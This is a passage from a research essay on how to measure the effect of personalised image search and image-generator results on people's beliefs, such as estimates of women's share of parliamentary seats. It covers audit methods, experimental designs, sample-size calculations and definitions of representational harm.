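The two estimates have each moved 5.4 points away from the truth, one up and one down. Their average is still 30 percent, so the average error is zero even though both users are now wrong.

More generally, if everyone starts with the right figure and gives the pictures the same weight,

average squared error = *w*² × (average skew² + variance of the displayed share between users).

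An audit that reports only an average gives the first term in the brackets. That term is zero here, and all of the error comes from the second term.

In their second audit, Rohrbach and colleagues sent identical searches for the US Senate from browsers with no history, and women's share of the pictures ranged from roughly 10 percent to half. The Senate was unusual, as results for most of the other countries' chambers varied by only several percentage points.

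Small sets of generated pictures also vary by chance, but the differences between users shrink as they see more pictures. If each picture has a 30 percent chance of showing a woman, most users will see women in 21 to 39 of their first 100 pictures. If a user's location or account skews every page in the same direction, more searching won't correct it, so researchers need to know why the pictures differ as well as by how much.

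### Location and language

Across the 11 countries from which Rohrbach's browsers searched, women's average share of the image results ranged from 20.6 percent in Canada to 24.7 percent in Germany for lower chambers, and from 20.0 percent in Canada to 29.1 percent in Australia for upper chambers. In the researchers' statistical model, the searcher's location accounted for a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The country whose parliament they searched for accounted for 5.8 points, even after allowing for how many women sit in that parliament. What people search for seems to matter much more than where they are. The researchers found no sign that any one browser consistently got more women than others in the same place, as one would expect if the differences between browsers were random.

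The language of the query also affected results in the first audit, where the share of women was about 4 percentage points higher for searches in a country's main language than for searches in a minority language, such as Spanish in the United States. An older study of Google and Bing, *Stereotypes in Search Engine Results* (2016), found almost no overlap between the pictures of women returned in countries that speak different languages. But two pages with no pictures in common can still show the same percentage of a group, so the lack of overlap doesn't establish that the percentages differed.

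The language of a prompt can have much larger effects on image generators. In *Beyond Content*, Saeed, Raza and colleagues (2025) chose 200 words whose grammatical gender goes against the stereotype, such as *une sentinelle*, the feminine French word for a guard. They put the words into prompts in five languages and compared the pictures with those from English translations. Masculine words produced 73 percent men, compared with 22 percent in English. Feminine words had a weaker effect, producing 38 percent women, compared with 28 percent in English. Articles and adjectives in the prompts also had to agree with the noun, so the models received several grammatical cues. The effect could be smaller for ordinary job titles, since the researchers picked words for which grammar and stereotype conflict.

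Changing the language of a prompt can reduce one skew and increase another. *BAFIS* (2026) found that German prompts produced less gender-biased images than English ones in most categories, but increased the proportion of white faces from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium by about 30 percent.

### One adjective

Even prompts in the same language can produce very different pictures. Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Prompt*, generated 15,000 portraits of hospital staff with six models, changing only the job and the adjective before "portrait". When they asked FLUX.1-dev for a "beautiful portrait" of a surgeon, 5 percent of the pictures showed men, compared with 67 percent for a "corporate portrait". Each figure comes from 100 pictures labelled by hand, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

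Qwen-Image showed only male surgeons whatever adjective was in the prompt, and all six models showed only female nurses. An auditor who wants to know what users see could therefore ignore their exact wording for some models and jobs, but would need it for others. The auditor would have to test several wordings to tell when the wording matters.

### History, memory and model updates

Researchers have much less evidence about the effect of a user's personal history, and most of it concerns text. According to *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Google wrote in 2011 that it adjusted results to a user's language, location, past searches and connections on its social network, Google+. In *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), Damião, Reis and colleagues tested more recent results with automated browsers in Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and New York. Some browsers first visited 20 news pages,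 either about the Israel–Palestine conflict or about subjects such as films and health, before searching Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo.

Lists of results differed more between locations than within them, especially for searches about the conflict. Adding a browsing history increased the differences further, but the increase was statistically significant only for Google, which says it doesn't use browsing history from outside its own services to tailor results. The study measured which web pages appeared and in what order, so it is hard to say how a history of 20 news pages would affect the share of women in a set of pictures.

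Chat memory can change text answers a great deal. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the answers back. The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models through the companies' programming interfaces, where the models had no memory of any user. When asked for five companies, the models without memory recommended Tesla 93 percent of the time and Patagonia 91 percent. In users' own accounts, the figures were 35 and 37 percent. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because a chat product can also have different settings and hidden instructions.

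Image generators now use personal data too. Google's *New ways to create personalized images in the Gemini app* describes a feature that lets Gemini use data from a user's connected Google apps to "fill in the blanks" in a short prompt such as "Design my dream house". Google first released it to paying subscribers in the US. heise online's *Google Photos & Nano Banana 2* noted in April 2026 that Europeans did not yet have to decide whether to use it. In June, *The Gemini app is bringing personalized image creation to more users* (Sharon, 2026) announced that eligible US users could use it for free. Only if users opt in can Gemini draw on their Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search data.

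If a user with this feature asks for "a politician", the prompt leaves the politician's sex open. Gemini might choose it based on the politicians the user watches on YouTube, or it might not use the user's data at all. Google's announcements don't cover this, and the studies of wording and language used no personal accounts. Current personalization methods also seem fairly clumsy. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) tested how well they could fit a picture of a product or topic to a user's history, and found that they had trouble interpreting complicated histories. But a picture that doesn't match the user's taste may still differ from what other users are shown.

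Finally, the models change. Balestrio's audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image dates from January 2026, and Google released Nano Banana 2 the next month. Companies also add hidden instructions to prompts and can change them without telling anyone. Vandewiele and colleagues avoided both problems by using only models they could run on their own computers. That makes their results repeatable, but it leaves out services such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

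### Seven ways to measure exposure

Researchers can imitate users, ask them what they saw, or record it. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit with clean browsers | What a system returns to someone with no history | Real users' queries, accounts and histories | Almost none |
| Audit with simulated profiles | How results change with a chosen feature, such as location | Whether any real user resembles the profile | Low, unless the profiles use real people's data |
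| Self-reports | What people noticed and remember, on any device | What they didn't notice, and exact proportions | Low |
| Browser extension | The pages that load in a person's browser | Phone apps, other devices, and where the person looked | High, since it can also record private searches |
| Donated data | Searches or chats from before the study began | Anything deleted, and often the results page itself | High, but people can check the data before sharing it |
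| Screenshots | Whatever is on the screen, in any app | Pictures that appear only briefly | Very high, since they can include messages and other people's details |
| Company logs | Queries and results for very large numbers of users | What people looked at, and what they saw on other services | High for individual records, low for totals |

### How well do imitations match real users?

A clean browser gives a useful baseline, and researchers can repeat the test exactly. But the researchers choose the queries, and Rohrbach and colleagues call their own "somewhat artificial". They suggest first collecting people's actual queries, through surveys or tracking, and then designing the audit around them.

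The figures for Tesla and Patagonia suggest that an audit without personal data can get the average badly wrong, as well as the spread. A researcher who tested only the models without memory would have concluded that nearly every user got a recommendation for Tesla, when about a third did. In the parliament example, the audit's average was correct.

Simulated profiles can come closer, but not reliably. Wang and colleagues gave the model a stranger's past chats chosen at random, past chats chosen for their relevance to the question, or a short description of an imaginary user. Both kinds of past chat produced less varied answers than real accounts did, while the descriptions tended to produce more varied ones. Even profiles that matched the variety of real accounts could produce the wrong average answer. The researchers recommend calibrating the profiles with answers from real users.

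Simulated profiles used to study search engines also have to pass as human. Damião and colleagues added delays and natural-looking typing, and received few of the puzzles that websites use to detect bots. They expect real users' results to vary more than their bots' did, because real histories are much longer. But simulation lets researchers change a single feature and hold the others constant. It also spares volunteers from entering sensitive queries that might affect what they see later.

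### What people say they saw

Asking people what they saw costs little and works for every device, but a finding from agenda-setting research gives reason for caution. *A world of two agendas* (2021) compared a traditional sample of news media with a sample based on what audience members said they read and watched. The traditional sample showed the stronger agenda-setting effect, meaning it predicted people's priorities better, even though the other sample should be closer to what they actually saw.

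Inaccurate self-reports could explain this, because researchers will analyse the wrong news if people misremember which outlets they use. The article favours a different explanation, in which outlets influence one another's choice of issues so much that people encounter the same issues whatever they read. The two samples correlated strongly, as we would expect if this were true. In that case, even perfect self-reports might not have done better. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that self-reports improve on a general sample, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate the self-reports are.

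The article concludes that traditional samples are still the best choice now that audiences are divided among many outlets. For image results, that advice applies only to the extent that users see similar pages. One typical page could represent most users' pages in searches for Japan's parliament, where the share of women differed by only a few points between browsers, but not in searches for the US Senate.

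People may also remember pictures they never saw. Many viewers in Gilliam and Iyengar's crime-news experiment remembered a suspect the report had not shown. Someone who thinks of politicians as men might similarly remember a page of portraits as having more men than it did.

Errors like these can distort an estimate of *w* in either direction. Suppose the displayed share varies between users with a standard deviation of 20 points, and people's memories of it contain random errors with the same standard deviation. The estimated weight would then be half the true one, or about 0.14 instead of 0.27. But if people's beliefs shape what they remember, their beliefs will match their reported exposure more closely than their actual exposure, and the pictures will seem more influential than they were.

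### Recording the pictures themselves

A browser extension can save the page as it loads, so researchers don't have to rely on what users remember. The saved page is the most direct record of an ordinary image search on a computer, though a person may look only at the top row of a page with 50 pictures. People who agree to install the extension may also be less worried about privacy than others and search for different things.

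Screenshots work in phone apps as well, but their accuracy depends on timing. A tool that takes a screenshot every five seconds has only a 30 percent chance of capturing a picture that someone scrolls past in 1.5 seconds. That may be enough to estimate the average share of women in the pictures a person sees in a month, but not to establish what they saw just before answering a question.

Donated data is more useful for studying image generators than search engines, because a chat history normally keeps the prompt with the pictures, whereas a search history usually lists only the queries and the links a person opened. Running an old query again won't recover the original page if the results have changed since. Wang's participants donated a small amount of data when they pasted answers into a survey. They could see what they were handing over, but the researchers had to trust them to copy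 it accurately. Users of Gemini's personalised images can also click a "Sources" button to see which photo guided a picture, and they could share that too.

Company logs could settle many of these questions, since a company can record what it sent to each user and which version of the model produced it. Google says it trains its models on some prompts and Gemini's responses to them, so it must keep at least some of both. Outside researchers can see such logs only if the company cooperates or the law requires it. Damião and colleagues point to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large search engines to provide data for monitoring compliance and gives academic researchers a way to seek access. It is less clear whether a separate image generator would have the same duty. Logs also don't record what users believe, so researchers would have to link them to survey answers,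 with each person's consent.

Researchers could intrude less on users' privacy by collecting less data. To estimate *w*, they need only the share displayed to each user and that user's estimates before and after. An extension could count the faces on the user's own computer and send only the totals, and a search company could run the same count on its logs. Nobody could then check the software's labels against the pictures, so a smaller group of volunteers would have to share the pictures too.

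## How can an effect be measured when each user shapes what they see?

Even a complete record of the pictures a user saw would not show how they affected that user's beliefs. Newspaper readers in 1968 had no say in what went on the front page, but people who use a search engine or an image generator shape what they see through their words and clicks. Those choices depend partly on what they already believe.

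### When beliefs affect the search

Suppose Ann thinks women hold 20 percent of the seats in parliament. She asks an image generator for "statesmen in a debating chamber", and 10 percent of the people in her pictures are women. Ben thinks the figure is 40 percent. He asks for "men and women debating in parliament", and 50 percent of the people in his pictures are women. Neither changes their estimate after seeing the pictures. A researcher who then compares them will find that the share of women was 40 points higher in Ben's pictures and that his estimate is 20 points higher than Ann's. The researcher could infer that the images have a weight of 0.5, when their true weight is 0.

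Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. Carla starts at 20 percent, thinks that is a disgrace and searches for "women in parliament", which returns 90 percent women. Dev starts at 40 percent, searches for "parliament" and sees 30 percent women. If *w* is 0.27, their new estimates are

0.73 × 20 + 0.27 × 90 = 38.9 percent

0.73 × 40 + 0.27 × 30 = 37.3 percent.

Carla saw 60 points more women than Dev, but her estimate is only 1.6 points higher, so *w* appears to be about 0.03.

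People's beliefs affect the words they search for, at least in text searches. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, rate how healthy they thought it was, and write a search term to find out more. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis then rated whether each term leaned towards risks or benefits. The ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with people's beliefs, although only 8 percent of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they thought. On six topics the researchers chose, such as caffeine and crime rates, the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.24. One search term is therefore only weak evidence of a person's beliefs, but a small bias could add up over many searches.

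Users' reactions can also change what a system shows them later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that altered at most one in 400 of each user's recommendations. Total use still rose by about 2 percent during the campaign week and night-time use by nearly 15 percent, and some of the increase lasted for several weeks. Effects that large are hard to explain by the altered recommendations alone. If users' reactions to image results also affect what they see later, a researcher who changes one page of results may also change the pages that follow.

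### Agenda-setting without a front page

McCombs and Shaw could rank the issues in the news and compare that list with the voters' list. If every user gets different results, there may be no single list to compare with public opinion. But personalisation does not always reduce what people see in common. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 37,561 readers who searched the *Washington Post*'s website in late 2024. The newspaper randomly chose some of them to get an AI-written answer above the usual results. The researchers defined shared topics as the quarter of topics that reached the most readers in the group without AI answers. Readers who got AI answers consumed 69 percent more information on those topics and read about a wider range of topics overall.

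The increase depends on counting an answer as consumed once it appears on the screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, shared topics reached 35 percent of readers with AI answers and 37 percent of readers without them. All the answers also drew on one newspaper's archive, so it's not very surprising that they shared topics.

Researchers don't need a shared agenda if they randomly decide who sees what. *Agenda Setting by News and by the Audience* (2022) did this in a 12-day experiment on a purpose-built news portal. For *Agenda Setting through Social Media* (2018), Feezell randomly invited university students to join one of two Facebook groups and posted about 50 stories to each over 75 days. Both groups got stories about science and technology. One also got news about immigration, climate change, Ukraine and local crime, while the other got stories with no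 political content.

Feezell and a co-author describe the results in *What's True, and Fake, About the Facebook Effect*, published in Behavioral Scientist. Among students who had considered none of the four issues important, 43 percent of the political group later changed their minds, compared with 29 percent of the other group. The 14-point difference is the estimated effect of the stories. Without the second group, Feezell could easily have attributed the whole 43 percent to Facebook, though many students would have changed their minds anyway because the issues were in the news.

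The students could still scroll past the stories, and posts from their friends and pages still filled the rest of their feeds. But they had not chosen which group they were invited to, so an existing interest in immigration can't explain why more people in the political group came to think it important. Feezell measured only how important people thought the issues were, not their positions on them.

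### Effects that spread to the control group

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, but people in an experiment may talk to each other. Suppose pictures raise viewers' estimates of women's share of parliament by 4 points, and the viewers' remarks raise their friends' estimates by 1 point. If those friends are the control group, the researchers will measure an effect of 3 points. If everyone saw the pictures, both the pictures and friends' remarks would influence people, and the full effect might be 5 points.

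Spillover can also happen through the search engine itself, which often uses earlier users' clicks to rank results. If the treatment group clicks on more pictures of women, the control group may start to see more women too. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, says that changing a feed algorithm alters how people interact rather than affecting each person in isolation.

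One solution is to assign everyone in a school, workplace or town to the same version, so that most conversations are between people who have seen similar pictures. A comparison between towns then includes the effect of conversation within each town. This design needs many more people than assigning individuals separately, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. If the ranking system learns from clicks everywhere, clicks in one town can also still change what people in another town see.

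### Opposite effects that cancel out

An average effect of zero can mean that nobody changed their mind, or that people changed their minds in opposite directions. *Compelling Arguments and Selective Agenda Setting* found an example in coverage of gun violence during the 2018 US midterm elections. Conservatives came to see the issue as more important when mainstream outlets reported on individual incidents, but less important when conservative outlets did. A study that added up each person's exposure from all outlets could have missed both effects.

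Personalised pictures can produce the same problem even if everyone reacts to them alike. If an experiment turned personalisation off for the two users in the audit example, whose pages showed 10 and 50 percent women, both would see 30 percent. One user's estimate would rise and the other's would fall, so on average personalisation would seem to have no effect on beliefs. To avoid this, researchers can compare how far people's estimates are from the truth, or relate each person's change in belief to the change in the share of women they saw.

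Researchers can also look for effects in separate groups, but if they test enough groups, some will show an effect by chance. They should choose the groups in advance and set a stricter threshold for significance when they test many.

### What each design estimates

Researchers have used several designs to deal with these problems, but the designs don't all measure the same effect. The table shows how each design would apply to pictures.

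| Design | What it estimates | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the ranking or the generated set after a user has entered a query or prompt | The effect of the displayed share on people who make that request | The effect of the words they chose |
| Reorder results with a browser extension for days or weeks | The effect of a changed mix of pictures, including how users respond to it | Phone apps, and pictures the system never returned |
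| Withhold personalisation from randomly chosen users | The effect of turning it off now | Anything it did to their beliefs earlier |
| Compare places before and after a staggered product launch | The average effect of the launch on everyone there, including people who hear about it from others | Other events that happened in one place but not the other |
| Interview a panel repeatedly and log what its members see | How closely exposure predicts later changes in belief | Whether something else caused both |

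### Changing the results of people's own searches

The first design randomizes the images after the user has chosen a search, so the share of women she sees doesn't depend on what she already believes. Ann can still ask for "statesmen", but chance decides whether one or five of her ten pictures show women. If people who see five women give estimates 4 points higher than people who see one, the weight on the images is 4 ÷ 40, or 0.1, because the share of women in the pictures differs by 40 points.

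Leung and Urminsky did something similar with text. In one study, 674 people named a food or drink, wrote their own search term and entered it into what they believed was a new search engine. The software ignored their wording, added either "health benefits" or "health risks" to the name of the food, and showed the top ten Google results. People shown results about benefits rated the food 0.68 points healthier, on average, than people shown results about risks. The paper reports a standardised effect of 1.97, which would be enormous, but its test statistic implies about 0.35. The 1.97 is probably the standard deviation of the ratings, printed in the wrong place.

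The researchers also tested for demand effects. They showed 251 people the same page of search results, but told each person that the results were for the benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both. Beliefs about caffeine did not differ significantly between the groups. An experiment on pictures could run the same test by showing identical pages under different queries.

Researchers can also change real search pages without building a search engine. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed Google's AI-written summaries and moved the other results up. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks per search on ordinary results, compared with 0.61 among people whose summaries were removed. That is 38 percent fewer clicks, a figure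 the researchers later revised to 39.8 percent in an article for ProMarket.

Agarwal and Sen checked this result using searches where Google produced no summary. The extension had nothing to remove in those searches, and the two groups clicked about equally often. A study of image results could make the same check with searches for mountains or kitchens, where changing how pictures of people are ranked should make no difference. The experiment measured clicks and satisfaction, not beliefs, so it shows only that the method works in ordinary searches. For another group, the extension sent every search to Google's conversational AI Mode. Many people in that group dropped out and others tried to get around the extension, which suggests that people will tolerate a change for two weeks only if it is fairly unobtrusive.

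### Extensions that reorder feeds

Most long field experiments have studied social media feeds. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how a browser extension can capture posts before they appear, then rescore and reorder them. The extension can also insert survey questions among the posts.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used this method on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension changed nothing for three days, then for the next week it moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees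 warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs.

Demand effects are an unlikely explanation, because 74 percent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. But the effects were only just significant, with a confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first group. They also weren't proportional to the changes in hostile posts. A 91 percent cut had an effect about as large as a 23 percent increase. That could be chance, or people may react more strongly to an increase in hostility than to a decrease. If pictures work in a similar way, a single constant *w* would not describe both increases and decreases.

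A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit over six months, with 9,386 people. Taken together, the algorithms reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, including a drop of 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform made such changes for everyone, partly because less hostile users would share less hostile posts, but their design can't test that. They also couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

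The extension added news from reliable sources to some people's feeds, up to 15 percent of all posts, but this had no significant effect on how much they knew about the news. People who scroll past accurate information for months may not take it in, and the same could be true of inaccurate pictures. But users ask to see image results, so those results may get more attention than a news story in a feed.

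### Turning personalisation down or off

Platforms can change far more than an extension can. In the 2020 US election study, academics worked with Meta to test changes to Facebook and Instagram. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these tests, which reduced how much 23,377 Facebook users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over three months, these sources supplied 36 percent of what the treatment group saw, compared with 54 percent for the control group.

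This made no measurable difference to eight sets of political attitudes and beliefs, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. They also looked for effects in groups they had chosen in advance, such as strong ideologues and people who knew little about politics. None of the 272 estimates was significant after correction for the number of tests, so there is no sign that opposite effects in different groups cancelled out.

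People saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but partly counteracted the change by being more likely to click on, like or comment on the ones they did see. The posts that replaced them came more often from politically neutral sources than from the other side, and only about 7 percent of what a typical user saw was about politics. Other Meta experiments removed reshared posts or political adverts, or replaced the algorithm's ranking with a chronological feed, and also found no effect on polarisation.

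In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think that feed algorithms may affect political opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

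Turning the algorithm on moved people's priorities closer to those of Republican voters. Participants got a score from 0 to 1 for how far they shared these priorities, which included inflation, immigration and crime. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm averaged 0.425, compared with 0.378 for those who did not. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of similar size. Neither change affected hostility between the parties or which party people supported.

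Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, which stay in their feeds after the algorithm is turned off. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8 percent of those who didn't switch. But the two halves of the experiment also involved different people. Only a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default, and they may have been easier to influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to turn the algorithm on for some people and then turn it off again for a random half of them.

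An experiment that withholds personalisation can't measure what years of personalisation have already done. If people learn from pictures, the ones they saw earlier will still influence them after the results change, so their estimates should move only slowly towards the share shown in the new results.

Not everyone sticks to their assigned feed, either; about 85 percent of participants said they used it most or all of the time. If that rate was the same in both groups, 85 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other used the algorithm, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dividing the measured effect of 0.047 by 0.7 would then give an effect of 0.067 on people who complied.

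### Product launches and logged exposure

Where researchers can't run an experiment, a company's own schedule may help. Google offered personalised images in the US before it did so in Europe. Researchers could have asked people in both places to estimate women's share of their parliament before and after the US launch, and calculated

effect = (change in the US) − (change in Europe).

This is called a difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two changes would have been equal without the launch, but an election in one of the places could easily make them differ. Agarwal and Sen raise the same objection to a study that compared traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to articles in other languages when Google introduced its AI summaries in the US. Launches at different times in many countries would be more convincing than a single launch, since an unrelated event is unlikely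 to follow the same timetable.

Panel studies with logged exposure need no cooperation from the company and no intervention. Researchers ask people for an estimate, record the pictures they see for a month, and ask again. This is close to the strictest of the designs that Geiß compared for newspapers and television, but with logs instead of self-reported news habits. If the first estimate is accurate, comparing the two estimates removes the false effect in Ann and Ben's case, because neither of them changed their mind. But someone who becomes interested in women's representation may both search for pictures of women politicians and read the official figures. Researchers would then wrongly attribute to the pictures what the person learned from the figures.

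*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) shows why a log has to include more than clicks. During the 2018 and 2020 US elections, the researchers' browser extension saved the Google results pages people saw, the links they followed and the other sites they visited. The results-page data covered 276 people in 2018 and 459 in 2020, though Northeastern University gives the numbers used in the published version as 275 and 418. The researchers scored news sites from −1 (shared only by Democrats on Twitter) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

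| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| News sites they opened from those results | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| All news sites they visited | 0.21 | 0.13 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, but they chose different things from it. A researcher who had only the browsing histories would have overestimated the difference in what Google showed people more than threefold. Browsing histories could be even more misleading for image searches, because people can look at a whole page of pictures without clicking on any.

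Differences in people's queries and backgrounds largely explained the small gap in what Google showed them. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that there is no filter bubble, meaning the algorithm isn't confining people to news that suits them. That seems right about the algorithm, but the wording of a query can reflect a belief, so a user can still get one-sided results from an engine that treats everyone alike. The study did not test whether the results changed people's opinions.

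### What carries over to images

The methods carry over to image search better than the numbers do. An extension that can reorder posts can also reorder a page of image results and record how many women appear in the top rows. But it can only reorder what the search engine returns. If five of the first 50 pictures show women, the extension could put one or five of them in the top ten, but it would need pictures from elsewhere to put eight there.

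To study an image generator, researchers could run their own service, produce 20 pictures for each prompt and randomly choose which four to show. They would have to leave out prompts that specify the person's sex, since someone who asked for a picture of a woman would notice four men. They would also have to analyse people's estimates by the first set shown. Users who dislike that set may ask for another, so comparing only the final sets would reintroduce reverse causation.

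The null results on Facebook are weak evidence about the size of *w*. Most of the feed experiments measured hostility between parties or other political attitudes, which people hold more firmly than their guesses about women's share of parliament. Policy priorities did shift on X, and Feezell's students changed their minds about which issues matter, so beliefs held less firmly may be easier to change. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* also found that posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other party than posts from a chronological feed did. Those readers were reacting to individual posts, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found no lasting effect on the same kind of feeling after seven weeks, though on a later version of the platform. The immediate effects in experiments on pictures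 may also shrink over time.

People also see the relevant content at different rates. Facebook users in the control group of Nyhan's experiment saw about 267 items a day, but a person may search for pictures of politicians only a few times a year. An extension could therefore run for a month without having anything to change. To avoid this problem, researchers could follow the *Washington Post* experiment, which assigned readers to a group only when they first used the search box. Researchers who study pictures could wait until someone searches for a job or an office, randomise the page then, and ask for an estimate a week later among other questions.

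### How many people such an experiment needs

The number depends mainly on *d*, the effect divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, with two groups of equal size, researchers need about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 16 / *d*².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

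If people's estimates of women's share have a standard deviation of 12 points, as in Rohrbach's August experiment, the 11-point effect of the extremely skewed page gives a *d* of about 0.9, and 20 people per group would be enough to detect it. An effect of 1.2 points would give a *d* of 0.1 and require 1,600 people per group. This smaller effect is a more realistic target for ordinary searches because it is close to the 1.1 points that Kay's weight implies for Google's old results for "CEO". Detecting an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found would require about 22,000 people per group.

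Asking people for an estimate before the experiment can reduce the number of people needed a good deal. If the first and second estimates have a correlation of *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*², so a correlation of 0.7 would reduce it from 1,600 people per group to about 800. Nyhan and colleagues had fewer than 12,000 people per group, which by the simple formula would let them detect an effect of 0.037 standard deviations on hostility between parties. They report that they could detect 0.019, which would require their earlier measurements to account for roughly three-quarters of the variation in people's answers.

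Other problems push the number up:

- If only half of the treatment group ever makes a relevant search, the average effect is halved and the required number quadruples, from 1,600 to 6,400 per group. Assigning people at the moment they search avoids this.
- If researchers assign whole groups of 20 to limit spillover, and members of a group are slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05 between their answers), they need nearly twice as many people, about 3,100 in each arm of the experiment.
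- If the pictures raise estimates by 0.1 standard deviations in one half of the population and lower them by the same amount in the other half, researchers need 1,600 people per group within each half to detect both effects reliably.
- With a product launch, most people never use the new feature. If 5 percent do, and it shifts their estimates by 4 points, the average moves by 0.2 points. Even a simple comparison of two groups would then need more than 57,000 people in each.

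People also drop out. Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last, about 22 percent as many. At that rate, researchers who want 3,200 responses to the last survey would need to start with about 14,400 people.

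## When does a changed belief count as epistemic harm, and how can it be scored?

An experiment with thousands of people in each group might show that ordinary image results lower people's estimates of women's share of parliament by one percentage point, without showing that the results harmed anyone. Some people may have started with estimates that were too high, and others may never use their estimates for anything.

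A skewed output, a changed belief, a less accurate belief and a worse decision are different things, and each can occur without the next, though discussions of biased systems often treat them as one. Suppose women hold 30 percent of the seats in a parliament and a page of results shows 20 percent, a skew of minus 10 percentage points. A viewer who read the official figure that morning may not change their estimate. A viewer who thought the figure was 42 percent will probably lower their estimate and end up closer to the truth. A third viewer's estimate may become less accurate without affecting how they vote or whom they hire.

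Skewed image results can also make decisions worse without giving people a false belief about numbers. A party official who knows exactly how many women sit in parliament may still pass over a strong candidate because a page of images of men has brought a stereotype to mind. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's hiring task, skewed pages changed which applicants participants chose, but no choice was a mistake, because participants had only the applicants' pictures to judge by. To detect worse decisions, researchers would have to make one applicant clearly better qualified and count how often people picked the other.

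### Harm to a group's standing

Representational harm is harm done by the way a system depicts a group. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that software that tags photographs can help keep some groups socially inferior, and that this harms the standing of the whole group rather than particular individuals. On this view, the harm can occur even if nobody believes anything false. If software mostly tags men with their professions and women with their looks, it stereotypes both, even if every tag is correct.

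An accurate page of image results showing mostly male politicians could therefore also count as representational harm, but it is hard to know when it does. Katzman and colleagues sort existing measurements into five kinds: looking for offensive tags, comparing how often different groups get each tag, comparing error rates, altering part of a picture to see whether the tags change, and inspecting the model's internal workings. All five examine the system or its training data, not the people who view the results.

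Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm rely on observable behaviour and leave it unclear whether an output causes inequality or only reflects it. Their definition would include changes in thoughts and feelings that may lead to harm. They add that a negative association isn't always wrong. A system that depicts less-educated people as less creditworthy may describe the economy correctly, and removing the association could get people loans without the support they need to repay them.

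A third approach separates what a system does from its effects. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrow this distinction from the philosophy of language. Someone who says "Can you pass the salt?" has made a request whether or not anyone passes it. Similarly, stereotyping is something a system does, and a changed belief is one possible effect. Corvi and colleagues conclude that researchers can't measure some harms from outputs alone. For example, only a study of people over time would detect whether biased text makes them withdraw from public debate.

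However, Corvi and colleagues also hold that an output entrenches a harmful hierarchy at the moment the system produces it. This makes their claim true by definition, even for an output that nobody reads, so no experiment could count against it. Their categories also apply to single pieces of text, but the skew in a page of image results exists only in the set. A page may show nine men and one woman without any one picture stereotyping anyone.

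### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

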